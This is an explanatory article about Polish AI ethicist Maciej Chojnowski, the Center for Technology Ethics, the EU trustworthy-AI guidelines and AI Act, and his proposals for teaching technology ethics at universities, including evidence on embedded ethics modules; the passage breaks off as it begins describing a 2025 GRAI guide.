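# Maciej Chojnowski's teaching and training on AI ethics in Poland

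## Maciej Chojnowski and the Center for Technology Ethics

Maciej Chojnowski is a Polish writer and editor who specialises in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the Center for Technology Ethics (Centrum Etyki Technologii, CET), a think tank at the Humanites Institute in Warsaw, and in January 2025 he was its programme director. No later record of his post was found, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

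Chojnowski has written an introduction to AI ethics for general readers, spoken on how universities should teach the ethics of technology, and edited a guide for organisations that use AI. Much of this work starts from a European Union standard for "trustworthy AI" that a group of experts drew up in 2019. His subject is what the people who design, buy and use AI systems owe to everyone those systems affect, and how they can meet those obligations at work.

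### Career

Chojnowski came to AI ethics through editing and popularising science. The fullest account of his career is the biographical note in GRAI's *Jak używać sztucznej inteligencji zgodnie z wytycznymi Komisji Europejskiej w zakresie etyki?* (2025), a guide he edited. The note gives no dates for his earlier jobs and lists no university teaching post among them.

One of those jobs was at ICM, the University of Warsaw's Interdisciplinary Centre for Mathematical and Computational Modelling. ICM runs supercomputers and, according to its *Data Centre* page, has supplied researchers and entrepreneurs with computing power for over 30 years. Chojnowski promoted high-performance computing there, the use of supercomputers for calculations far beyond the capacity of an ordinary computer. He also helped create Otwarta Nauka ("Open Science"), a website that popularised open access to research and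 data.

He was also an editor at sztucznainteligencja.org.pl, a website about AI, where he covered ethics and law. The National Information Processing Institute, a state research institute in Warsaw, launched the site with the support of the science ministry, as polishscience.pl reported at the time. On the institute's *About US* page, the editors called it the first Polish non-commercial website about AI. They promised daily news, interviews and expert comment in language anyone could follow, and said they checked their material with the institute's experts and university scholars.

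Chojnowski interviewed Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, for this site. Floridi also sat on the expert group behind the EU's 2019 guidelines. Chojnowski asked him why the digital age needs a new philosophical framework. Floridi answered that digital technologies create new environments and change concepts inherited from modernity, such as personal identity. He thinks a new Aristotle, Kant or Marx would be working on these transformations today.

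By January 2025 Chojnowski also belonged to two expert bodies. One is Technical Committee 338 on AI at PKN, the Polish standards organisation. PKN proposed an AI committee in September 2023, according to a notice in *Aktualności*, the news page of the government's AI portal. The committee leads Poland's cooperation with the international and European committees that write AI standards (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and CEN/CLC/JTC 21). These standards give detailed instructions for tasks such as managing the risks of an AI system. Companies don't have to follow them. But if a company follows a European standard that the European Commission has recognised under EU AI law, the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

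The other body is GRAI (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji), the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence at the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It began in 2020 to support Poland's national AI policy of that year, and has 350 experts in 14 subgroups, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Notices in gov.pl's *Aktualności* from 2025 state that the experts come from universities and business and work without pay. New experts join by filling in an application form. The group previously belonged to the Chancellery of the Prime Minister, where its work included recommendations, project proposals and educational campaigns on new technologies, according to Moje Państwo's *GRAI*. Preparing the assumptions for such campaigns is still one of its three aims, according to Wrocław University of Science and Technology's *Anna Lamek member of the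 Artificial Intelligence Working Group (GRAI)*.

Within GRAI, Chojnowski chaired the ethics and law subgroup's work on the 2025 guide. He also led a project on Ethics by Design, a method for building ethical requirements into an AI system from the start of its design. The guide opens with a notice that GRAI's experts alone are responsible for its contents and that readers should not take their views as the official position of the Council of Ministers.

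### The Center and the Humanites Institute

The Center existed by March 2021, when the University of Lodz announced that Dominika Kaczorowska-Spychalska, who headed a centre for smart technologies at its Faculty of Management, had joined the Center's Programme Council. The announcement, *Dr D. Kaczorowska-Spychalska is in the international council of CET* (2021), is also the best account of why the Center was founded. Its founders saw AI, robotics and the Internet of Things as a source of threats as well as opportunities. They wanted to prevent digital exclusion, discrimination, surveillance and disinformation, among other things, and thought the way to do so was to involve many more groups of people in designing technology.

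Several of their plans were educational in a broad sense. The Center would promote international recommendations on the ethics of technology, spread methods for designing technology in line with values, host debate between sectors that seldom meet, and try to influence legislation. The founders also believed that this approach would give Polish companies a chance to compete abroad. These were intentions from the Center's early days, announced by a partner institution that was celebrating a colleague's appointment.

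The Programme Council had over a dozen members in 2021, including ethicists, economists, lawyers and IT specialists from universities, business, public administration and non-governmental organisations. The founders also made sure that people with disabilities were represented. Zofia Dzik, the founder and president of the Humanites Institute, chaired the council. Robert Sroka, a business ethicist at Kozminski University and a partner at the investment fund Abris Capital, was a member of the Center's council in January 2025. No complete list of members is available.

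When the University of Lodz announced the appointment, Dzik said that "technology is neither good nor bad" and that people give it an ethical label according to the purposes for which they use it. Philosophers call this the instrumental view of technology. In his talk on university teaching, *Etyka technologii w programie kształcenia akademickiego doby AI*, Chojnowski (2024) treated this view, on which AI is like a hammer or a knife, as one of several. Another was the deterministic view, on which technology shapes how society behaves and people have no influence over its course. An ethics course can concentrate on users and their purposes if AI is a neutral tool, but engineers need the course at least as much if design choices already favour some outcomes over others.

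The Humanites Institute, the Center's parent, deals with people and technology generally, and its full name now includes "Człowiek i Technologia" ("Human and Technology"). Dzik summed up its programme in the title of an essay, "Uczłowieczyć technologiczną rewolucję" ("Humanising the technological revolution"), written for Pomorski Thinkletter's 2021 collection on humans and algorithms, *Człowiek vs. algorytmy i sztuczna inteligencja*.

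On 3 December 2026 the Institute held a conference in Warsaw to present a Charter of Human Rights in the Age of AI, which its initiators hope will protect human dignity, freedom and agency. Konkel (2026), in *Nie chcę rozmawiać z botem. Czy jeszcze mam wybór?*, reported that speakers from science, business, the clergy and civil society agreed that AI is necessary and can bring great benefits. Their worry was about who will decide how people use it. Jan Szuster, an engineer who created a system that helps blind people to find their way in public places, drew attention to people whom society excludes because they are offline. A caller may have a formal right to refuse to talk to a bot, but the choice is illusory if the price is forty-second place in the queue for a human. (Konkel gives the name of the Institute's president as Zofia Wilk. Whether she is Dzik's successor or Dzik under another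 surname is unclear.)

### Trustworthy AI

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust for as long as the system is in use. The guidelines deal mainly with ethics and robustness.

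The experts began with fundamental rights and derived four ethical principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system works and why it produced a given result). Since principles as general as these give an engineer or a manager little to act on, the group turned them into seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make their own informed decisions when they use the system, and someone can step in to correct or stop it.
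- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is accurate and reliable, resists attacks, and has a fallback for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance.** The organisation protects personal data, checks the quality of its data and controls who has access.
- **Transparency.** Developers document how the system works and can explain its decisions, and users know that they are dealing with a machine.
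- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The system does not treat groups unfairly, people with disabilities can use it, and its developers consult those whom it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** Developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment, including the energy that the system consumes.
- **Accountability.** Somebody answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can seek redress.

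The guidelines also list questions an organisation can use to check its own systems against each requirement. The guidelines are an example of principlism, an approach to ethics that works from a short list of general principles, as codes of professional ethics do.

The guidelines are voluntary, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal. The AI Act, the EU's June 2024 regulation on AI, is binding and applies directly in every member state, including Poland. National authorities can punish breaches. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets heavy obligations for "high-risk" systems and requires certain disclosures for others, such as chatbots. Most remaining systems are subject to few obligations or none.

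The Act counts software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so under the 2024 text its supplier must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Fines for failing to do so can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for banned practices the ceiling is €35 million or 7%. A film recommendation service usually falls outside the high-risk class, but its owners may still choose to ask all seven questions about fairness, well-being and the rest.

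The two documents overlap a good deal. The Act makes human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency legal duties for high-risk systems, and it encourages the makers of other systems to adopt voluntary codes of conduct that draw on the 2019 guidelines. In his chapter of the GRAI guide, Sroka traces both documents to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which EU institutions signed in Nice in 2000 and which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. On this reading, the values behind the guidelines were already law, and only the detailed advice on how to honour them is voluntary.

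Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has also required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as best they can, that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. In November 2025, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed dropping this duty and having the Commission and member states encourage such training instead, so the wording of Article 4 may have changed.

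Neither the guidelines nor the Act, however, can specify what a particular team should do on a particular day. The organisers of a 2023 conference on Ethics by Design, including the Center, started from this point. In the book of abstracts, Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *Conference Ethics by Design* (2024), they called the EU's values, principles and requirements "only the first step". Chojnowski's contribution concerned the sixth requirement. He argued that an organisation that wants to show that its AI serves well-being will be tempted to measure well-being, and may thereby reduce human experience to a handful of numbers, which is the kind of simplification that critics of AI object to. He wanted people to keep measuring, but to treat the figures as a proxy and adapt them to each context. He thought that only those with a sufficient background in AI ethics could do this.

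## Courses, conferences and an introductory book

Chojnowski holds that applying the EU's requirements takes a grounding in AI ethics, but there is no public record of him designing or leading a postgraduate programme, or a course, workshop or training session for companies, public bodies or schools. He may have done so, since organisations that train other firms' staff often publish nothing about it. The public record of his and the Center's teaching consists of an account of whom they wanted to teach, an online conference and an introductory book.

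### Managers first

In a 2021 interview with Creative Vibes, a quarterly of the Faculty of Management at the University of Lodz, Chojnowski explained whom the Center wanted to reach. The interviewer, Kaczorowska-Spychalska, was a colleague who sat on the Center's Programme Council, but she still asked him whether ethics slows business down and whether the biggest technology companies will set the standards for everyone else.

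He told her that the Center worked mainly on decision-makers' attitudes, because managers determine what large organisations do. The more of them understand the ethics of technology, he said, the more demand there will be for responsibly designed products. He wanted them to see new laws and codes of ethics as practical tools, though many saw them as bureaucrats' whims or fairy tales for improving a company's image. He said the Center would show companies "in various ways" how to take ethics seriously, but did not specify how.

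This plan works only if awareness changes what people do, and in the same interview Chojnowski gave a reason to doubt that it does. Social media users know that companies collect their data and can manipulate them, and they find this outrageous, but most carry on as before. He attributed this partly to dependence and partly to a lack of sensible guidance on whether to leave social media altogether or just spend less time there. He said that complaining about manipulation without changing one's habits is a bit like protesting against Mark Zuckerberg in Facebook posts. If he is right about users, a lecture on the dangers of AI would probably do little for managers either. They would need practice in making particular decisions, such as whether to buy a given system and what to ask its supplier.

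Managers also need a reason to adopt high standards, and Chojnowski offered a commercial one. He argued that high standards stimulate invention, and that European companies that adopt them early will be better placed once the market catches up, provided that the largest companies have not taken them over by then. He admitted that this depends on customers wanting products that meet these standards, and he looked to national and EU law to encourage companies to make them.

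Chojnowski thought companies' voluntary codes needed to be combined with law. Critics often regard such self-regulation as a ploy to delay legislation, but he thought law alone would be rigid and always late. Drawing on a book by Sroka about trade associations, he suggested certificates and industry tribunals whose members represent different interests. A company that broke the rules would risk being sanctioned or expelled by its own association.

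Chojnowski thought it was too early to say whether companies would use Ethics by Design, the method he later promoted within GRAI. He expected future law and the conditions attached to EU research funding to matter a good deal.

According to the biographical note printed with the interview, Chojnowski has a degree in Polish philology from the University of Warsaw, is a journalist by profession, and had by then interviewed dozens of engineers, philosophers of technology and lawyers. He had also helped to organise a series of hackathons, events at which teams of programmers build something in a day or two, called Wielkie Wyzwania Programistyczne ("Great Programming Challenges"). Of his known activities, these are the closest to a practical workshop, but there is no sign that they covered ethics. Three years after the interview, he ended his talk on university teaching with an invitation to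 cooperate, again without mentioning a course of his own.

### The 2023 conference

On 26 October 2023 the Center held an online conference, "Ethics by Design: responsible development of technology in the ESG ecosystem". Its partners were the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Philosophy and an institute of the Łukasiewicz network, a group of Polish research institutes. The institute appears as ORGMASZ in the announcement, Łukasiewicz – ORGMASZ's *Ethics by Design 23* (2023), and as ITECH in Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *Book of Abstracts* (2024), published the following February.

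The Center seems to have joined an existing series. An event with nearly the same title took place in June 2022, and its programme, University of Warsaw's *Ethics By Design* (2022), lists neither Chojnowski nor the Center. Five of the 2022 speakers returned in 2023. Only one of the 17 contributions to the 2023 conference, Chojnowski's, came from the Center, so it is hard to tell how much of the programme was the Center's work.

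ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", the three headings under which companies report on their wider effects to investors and regulators. The organisers thought that linking Ethics by Design to ESG was one of the most promising ways to get more companies to adopt it. A company that already reports on its emissions and treatment of staff has people, auditors and deadlines for the job, and can include its algorithms in the same reports. The organisers also suggested that companies which met rigorous ethical standards would become more innovative and be valued more highly, but gave no evidence for this.

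They proposed topics under each heading:

- **Environmental:** the ethics of clean water and energy technology, and of going green and digital at the same time.
- **Social:** the neglected "S" in ESG, and Ethics by Design in medicine, finance, insurance and human resources.
- **Governance:** ethical leadership in uncertain times, the use of ESG analysis to audit AI, and what AI can contribute to ESG.

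The organisers used "Ethics by Design" loosely, for applied ethics of technology in general, so the programme was mixed. One abstract describes a way of making 3D-printed forearm supports and does not mention ethics. The organisers addressed the call for papers to researchers, including students and those early in their careers, and nearly all the speakers came from universities or research institutes. They did not ask managers, the group Chojnowski had put first in 2021, to speak, though some may have attended.

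Zuzanna Machniak of the Jagiellonian University explained how ESG rules affect companies too small to be directly covered by them. A small financial technology firm may have a large customer that must answer for its suppliers, or an investor that must disclose the harmful effects of its investments. Either can demand ESG data from the firm and go elsewhere if it has none. This is the best argument in the abstracts for the organisers' strategy, because customers and investors could ask about AI in the same way. Machniak also listed drawbacks, including unclear rules, a lack of reliable data and the risk of greenwashing. The pressure on small firms may since have weakened, because in February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the companies covered by the main EU directive on sustainability reporting.

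Brandt Dainow of Maynooth University presented the EU's version of Ethics by Design, which he had helped to develop. According to his abstract, all applicants for EU funding for AI research, worth €1.5 billion a year, must now show that their projects conform to it. If so, funding rules had become the kind of incentive Chojnowski had expected. Dainow added that designers should ideally receive training in the method before using it.

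Two other speakers discussed education directly. Gosia Płotka of the University of Northampton asked why universities do not treat computer ethics like any other subject, and suggested designing better education before considering yet another regulation. Veikko Ikonen described staff training at VTT, a large Finnish research institute. Between June 2022 and June 2023, VTT ran around 40 workshops for research teams, with short introductions to sustainability, ethics, safety and diversity. In December 2022 it launched an online course on research ethics that was compulsory for most employees. VTT collected feedback on both and planned to use it in later editions. Ikonen's abstract does not include the results, but it does include dates, numbers and the audience, which are missing for any training by the Center.

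In his own talk, on measuring well-being, Chojnowski traced the idea to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who proposed judging an action by adding up the pleasures and pains it causes. Modern measures use subjective indicators, such as how satisfied people are with their lives, or objective ones, such as income and health. They may cover anything from one person to the whole world.

The old objections to Bentham also apply to these measures. In experience sampling, researchers ask people at intervals to put a number on how they feel. But two employees who both answer "seven" may not feel equally well, and it is unclear what the sum of their answers means. Critics also object that a science of well-being cannot be objective, because it has to assume some view of what is good for people. Chojnowski connected this with Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*, in which she warns that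 AI's classification systems simplify the world to make it easier to compute.

His title describes quantified well-being as "a viable goal, unattainable ideal, or technocratic misconception". It is a viable goal if we treat it as a proxy, an unattainable ideal if we expect to measure well-being perfectly and govern by the result, and a misconception if we think that behavioural data capture the essence of a good life. Suppose a company introduces scheduling software and average staff satisfaction rises. The software may have helped, or the unhappiest workers may have left, and someone has to find out which before the figure goes into a report.

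This is slightly at odds with the theme of the conference, since ESG reports rely heavily on such figures. Chojnowski nevertheless thought that the requirements for trustworthy AI would have a real effect only if companies combined them with the emerging ESG standards. He did not explain how a company under pressure to produce comparable figures could also do the careful, case-by-case interpretation he asked for.

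All these descriptions come from the organisers and speakers, and an abstract records only what a speaker planned to say. No attendance figures, press reports or participants' comments are available, so the quality of the discussion and its effect on anyone's work are unknown.

There is limited evidence of a second event, a conference called "Etyka sztucznej inteligencji: od zasad do praktyki" ("The ethics of AI: from principles to practice"). *Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji*, an undated Politechnika Warszawska paper on codes of AI ethics, cites an article about it. The article, whose title presents competition through values as the future of the AI market, appeared on a website that seems to be the Center's. The conference must have taken place before the EU passed the AI Act, because the paper describes the EU as having no AI law yet. Its organisers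 and speakers are not known.

The citation is a modest sign of outside interest. It appears in a footnote alongside two other articles, as an example of attempts to describe and compare the more than 200 existing codes. The same paper quotes an article on the danger of leaving AI ethics to technology companies, published on sztucznainteligencja.org.pl, the website where Chojnowski was an editor. He made a similar point in the 2021 interview, but the footnote does not name the article's author.

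### The introductory book

Chojnowski's book *Etyka sztucznej inteligencji. Wprowadzenie* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction") was published in Warsaw in 2022. It is his only known teaching text for general readers. Public references to it are brief and omit the publisher, a chapter outline, a summary of the argument and whether it is still on sale.

The biographical note in the GRAI guide describes the book as the first popular-science synthesis in Polish on the responsible development of AI. Chojnowski edited the guide, and contributors usually supply such notes themselves, so the description is probably his own.

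The claim is plausible but narrow. Aleksandra Przegalińska and Paweł Oksanowicz had already published a popular book in Polish about AI, *Sztuczna inteligencja. Nieludzka, arcyludzka* ("Artificial Intelligence: Inhuman, All Too Human"), in 2020, but it covers AI in general and so arguably belongs to a different category. The words "popular-science" and "synthesis" also exclude scholarly works and collections of essays. Only an earlier Polish book for lay readers that surveyed responsible AI as a whole would refute the claim. No such book has come to light, though no independent source has confirmed that there was none.

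*Luna i Sol w poszukiwaniu zaginionych rodziców* ("Luna and Sol in Search of Their Missing Parents") is a later, self-published introduction to AI ethics for young children. Its author, interviewed by the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI, 2024), developed it from bedtime stories he told his son. He regards children as the weakest link in the world of technology and business, partly because their parents do not fully understand AI and so cannot always help them. The book appeared two years after Chojnowski's, so it does not affect his claim to have been first.

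Chojnowski's introduction has no known reviews and is not known to be on any university reading list. A recent Polish legal monograph that discusses AI in the public sector cites page 8 of the book to support the statement that AI has not yet been shown to surpass human cognitive abilities. That statement was reasonable in 2022, but AI systems have since overtaken people at many intellectual tasks, so anyone who teaches from the book today would need to add a newer account of what the technology can do.

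## The 2024 proposal for teaching technology ethics at universities

On 15 October 2024 Chojnowski spoke at WSB University's sixth Academic Quality Forum, a Polish conference on improving university teaching. According to the university's *V Academic Quality Forum*, the fifth forum drew more than 200 people from universities, secondary schools, businesses and other institutions. No attendance figure is available for the sixth.

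The slides are the only known record of the talk. They are terse, and in places a reader has to guess how Chojnowski got from one point to the next. But they contain his most detailed known account of how to teach the ethics of technology.

### Why teach it

Chojnowski began with what technology is, because he thought the reasons for teaching its ethics depend on the answer. He took four views from Steven Umbrello's book *Technology Ethics*: instrumentalism, determinism, constructivism and interactionism. The instrumental view treats AI as a neutral tool. Constructivism holds that technology is a product of social forces, so we should focus on those forces rather than on the tools. Chojnowski preferred interactionism, which treats technology as a system or a piece of social infrastructure. It keeps parts of the instrumental and constructivist views, rejects determinism and makes responsible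 design important.

A teacher's choice among these views affects what they teach. A determinist has little reason to train designers, because on that view designers cannot change the outcome. A strict constructivist would have students study companies and governments and would not hold engineers responsible. An interactionist has to teach how a system works as well as who built it and why. Chojnowski states in his slides that interactionists reject determinism, but he gives no argument against it there.

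Chojnowski then divided the problems of AI into three classes, following Bernd Stahl, a scholar of computer ethics. The first comes from machine learning: biased algorithms discriminate, people cannot easily verify the results of deep learning systems, and correlating seemingly neutral data may invade someone's privacy. The second comes from living in a digital world, and includes unemployment, surveillance, monopolies, AI's carbon footprint, damage to democracy and a shrinking sense of control over one's life. The third, which he called "metaphysical", covers human enhancement, the status of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the risk of superintelligence.

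That label dates from October 2024 and now makes the matter sound more remote than many forecasters think it is. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Chojnowski drew on Floridi, the philosopher he had once interviewed, to argue that universities should teach ethics as well as law. In Floridi's view, law determines what is allowed and forbidden, while ethics suggests what to do so that we can live in a better world. A bank that obeys every lending rule still has to decide how many risky loans to make.

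### Whom to teach

To decide who needs the subject, Chojnowski asked who is responsible for AI. He used a scheme of AI governance that the Center was developing. "AI governance" here means all the people, institutions, processes and tools by which we manage AI, from international bodies down to individuals. The Center's scheme has four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it involves | Who is responsible |
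|---|---|---|
| Institutionalisation | Setting the rules, through laws such as the AI Act or through voluntary codes | Governments, regulators, supervisory bodies, trade associations, boards and managers |
| Operationalisation and contextualisation | Meeting the requirements of trustworthy AI in a particular project, with methods such as Ethics by Design or ISO standards | AI project managers, programmers, suppliers, boards, and all staff who use AI |
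| Integration | Joining this work to other efforts, for example on cybersecurity or the well-being of people and nature | Governments, regulators, industry bodies, boards and managers |
| Internalisation | Moving from a formal concern with procedures to actually holding the values that the organisation declares | The whole organisation, especially its leaders |

Every row includes people who run organisations, which fits the Center's earlier decision to focus on managers. Only one row explicitly lists programmers.

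Chojnowski concluded that the subject concerns at least five fields: philosophy, computer science, law, management, and any science that uses AI for research. Lecturers and researchers need it as well as students. He therefore wanted universities to offer different courses for different degree programmes, levels and audiences. This would take much more work than adding an ethics course for programmers, and he did not suggest where a university should start.

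### What to teach

Chojnowski wanted students to know the main ethical theories, be able to argue in ethical terms, and notice who has a stake in a system and where values conflict. He also wanted to shape their habits and character, so that they would treat ethical questions as a priority, deal with them while designing a system, and regard moral virtues as "skills" that belong to a programmer's ethos. Another aim was for people at universities to stop treating the ethical requirements of their own research projects as a formality.

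In his scheme "technology ethics" has four senses. It is a branch of philosophy, a means of self-regulation through voluntary codes, a practical ability to turn abstract requirements into design decisions, and a form of self-development in which people cultivate virtues such as prudence. He thought a programme must include all four, because each goes wrong when taught alone:

- Theory alone is too abstract.
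- Codes alone are superficial and encourage formalism.
- Technical proficiency without commitment reduces ethics to procedure.
- Moral sensitivity without theory or codes is ignorance.

He added that people who can recognise a problem but cannot solve it in their own line of work are incompetent. This is probably his most useful warning for teachers, since it rules out classes in which students only discuss a scandal and agree that it was bad.

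Chojnowski also noted that many of the problems are political. Ethics in the narrow sense guides individual conduct, while political philosophy deals with how to organise society and its institutions. A conscientious programmer can do little about a monopoly, for example, so a course built around personal virtue would miss much of his second class of problems unless it also included some political philosophy.

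### How to teach it

Chojnowski asked course designers to balance philosophy with technology and theory with practice, but he did not suggest any proportions. Theory has the advantage of being universal, and practice that of being current. He took both balances from a paper by Tuovinen and Rohunen on teaching AI ethics to engineering students.

His model was Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme that places ethics modules inside ordinary computer science courses. He described it as modular, distributed across the degree and reinforced by repetition. In *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) traced the idea to two popular electives on ethics and computing. The teachers of these electives noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it when absorbed in a technical task. They hoped that regular practice would make ethical thinking a habit.

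In each participating course, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with the lecturer to find an ethical issue in the technical material. The philosopher then leads one or two classes on it and designs an assignment. Harvard tried this in 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018. In a course on designing interactive systems, for instance, students imagined they were developers deciding whether to make their company's website accessible to disabled people, even if it meant working in their own time. They then asked the same question about their own final projects.

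According to the journal version of *Embedded EthiCS*, the programme typically takes only three hours of the lecturer's time per course. The philosopher does most of the work, spending 14 to 20 hours a week preparing and teaching three or four modules.

*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) repeats the objection that embedded teaching is so tied to particular contexts that students get no overall framework for making decisions in new ones. The theory Chojnowski insists on would answer this objection, but one or two class meetings leave little time to teach it. He presented embedding as an alternative to a separate ethics course, though a university could do both, as Virginia Tech does.

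### An illustration: a loan-scoring model

Chojnowski's slides contain no sample lesson, but a lecturer could, for example, apply his scheme to a machine-learning class in which students train a model to predict who will repay a loan.

They test the model on 100 past borrowers from each of two districts. In district A, 80 repaid, and in district B, 50 did. The model would have approved 80 people in A, of whom 72 repaid, and 40 in B, of whom 36 repaid. The repayment rate among approved borrowers is therefore 90% in both districts, which looks fair. But the model would have approved 90% of the borrowers who repaid in A (72 of 80) and only 72% of those in B (36 of 50).

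To give reliable borrowers in B the same 90% chance, the bank has to lower its approval threshold there. If the model then approves 60 people in B and 45 of them repay, nine more people get a loan they can repay, and eleven more get one they can't.

The philosopher then takes over with two theories of discrimination. On an anti-classification theory, it is wrong to treat people differently because of their group, so a separate bar for B is suspect. On an anti-subordination theory, the wrong is keeping a disadvantaged group down, so the bank may have a duty to lower the bar. Harvard's machine-learning module used both theories to discuss a hiring case and introduced a theorem showing that several formal fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, except in special cases.

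Students then consult the AI Act, whose 2024 text classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and the fairness requirement in the EU guidelines. Neither determines where to set the threshold, so each student chooses one and defends it in a page addressed to the bank's board, because the board is responsible for lending policy, which the programmer usually isn't. The page counts towards the grade.

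Self-development is harder to plan. The lecturer might ask students to explain the decision to a classmate playing a reliable borrower from B who was turned down by the bank. For reinforcement, students in a later course on databases could discuss whether the same bank may buy applicants' shopping records.

### Evidence on embedded ethics

Most of the evidence is self-reported by students. In Harvard's pilot, at least 80% of survey respondents in each course found the ethics session interesting. In some courses, fewer agreed that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues, and in the introductory AI course 60% did. Grosz and colleagues expected the benefits of the modules to compound over a degree but had not yet measured the long-term effect.

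Researchers at the University of Toronto have tested part of this. Their 2022 study, summarised in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, found that students became more interested in ethics and more confident about identifying and discussing ethical issues after two modules in an early computer science course. According to one reader's *Notes on* the study, the treatment group had 217 students and the control group had 624, and the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random.

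The Toronto team then asked whether more modules work better. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) reports that the benefit of a first module was reproducible, but that several modules in one semester did not raise students' confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level. Later modules therefore seem to maintain confidence rather than increase it. This is still fairly good news for Chojnowski's scheme, because a few modules spread over a degree may be enough, and universities can manage a few.

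Two studies from 2025 compared students before and after embedded teaching, both without a control group. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, surveyed students in three courses at Virginia Tech. In the second-year course (444 students) and the third-year course (121), students wrote about ethical issues raised by the technical material. For example, students learning about priority queues read about discrimination in organ donation queues.

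Both groups became more confident that they could reason about such issues and defend a position. In the final-year project course (38 students), the only significant gain was in students' confidence that they knew how ethical issues might arise in their careers. The difference may be due to the small sample or to the separate ethics course these students had already taken. Half the students in each of the two larger courses wanted similar assignments elsewhere.

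Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, built ethics into the lectures, homework and project of a graduate machine-learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. Students wrote short essays about AI in medicine and hiring at the start and end of the course. The average depth of discussion rose from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the 33 students who completed both surveys also improved significantly on their own earlier answers. Scores on a 28-item questionnaire about attitudes did not change significantly, though students had already agreed strongly at the start that design should take account of ethics.

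The essays are better evidence than self-rated confidence, but they show only a small gain, and the researchers could not tell whether any students had used AI to write them. They also had to drop fairness from the main analysis because the scorers agreed only about half the time on how deeply a student had discussed it. This suggests that the loan-scoring exercise would also be hard to grade consistently.

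None of this shows that embedding works better than a separate course. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a dedicated ethics course scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and agency, but they also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve social problems, which is roughly the opposite of what Chojnowski would want. The survey did not ask about embedded modules, and it cannot show whether the courses caused either difference.

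There is less evidence about what students do later. In a 2024 study, the Toronto team asked students about their work placements and found some signs that the modules had helped them recognise and handle ethical situations there. The researchers called for further assessment.

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. The study had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so the students might have cared even less about ethics without it. But many knowingly applied for jobs that conflicted with their stated values, much like the social media users Chojnowski had described in 2021.

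It is also partly unknown whether ethics teaching in one technical course carries over into the next. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper from November, lists this as an untested question for theoretical computer science courses.

### Barriers

Chojnowski's last substantive slide names six barriers, without remedies:

- People do not see the problem, belittle it or have no incentive to act.
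- They lack interdisciplinary skills or are unwilling to cooperate.
- Different disciplines think and solve problems differently.
- There are not enough staff.
- The institution gives no support.
- Ethics does not count towards grades.

The last of these is the easiest to remove. Harvard's teachers recommend an assignment that counts toward the grade, even if only a little. At Virginia Tech, the ethics work was worth 1.5% of the grade in one course and 5% in another.

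Harvard's experience also helps with gaps in skills and differences in ways of thinking. Philosophers there worried that they knew too little about computing, computer scientists were reluctant to discuss ethics, and some students struggled with questions that have no single correct answer. Designing modules together eased the teachers' worries, and the philosophers needed less technical knowledge than many had expected. This only works if both sides are willing to cooperate, and Chojnowski did not explain how to persuade those who aren't.

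Staffing looks like the most serious barrier, since the Harvard model relies on doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in philosophy. There are other ways to staff the teaching. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues reported that students' attitudes and sense of preparedness improved at Northeastern University, which has no doctoral programme in philosophy. In Colorado, the machine-learning lecturer designed the material with an education specialist. But these examples concern computer science, and Chojnowski also wanted to reach four other fields, as well as lecturers and researchers. Even within computer science, modular teaching is hard to extend across many courses, according to *Ethics Training Agents* (2026).

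Chojnowski gave university leaders reasons to care about the subject, but his slides contain no budget, timetable or plan for a pilot. Harvard needed money for teaching assistants and a senior fellow to train them, and it needed administrators to coordinate two departments. A Polish university following his advice would have to work out its own equivalent. There is no known published response to the talk, and no university is known to have adopted the proposal.

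## The 2025 guide for organisations and government

In January 2025, the ethics and law subgroup of GRAI published a guide to using AI in line with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Chojnowski chaired the work and edited the text. The guide is a collection of nine chapters, about 70 pages long, with no exercises or lesson plans.

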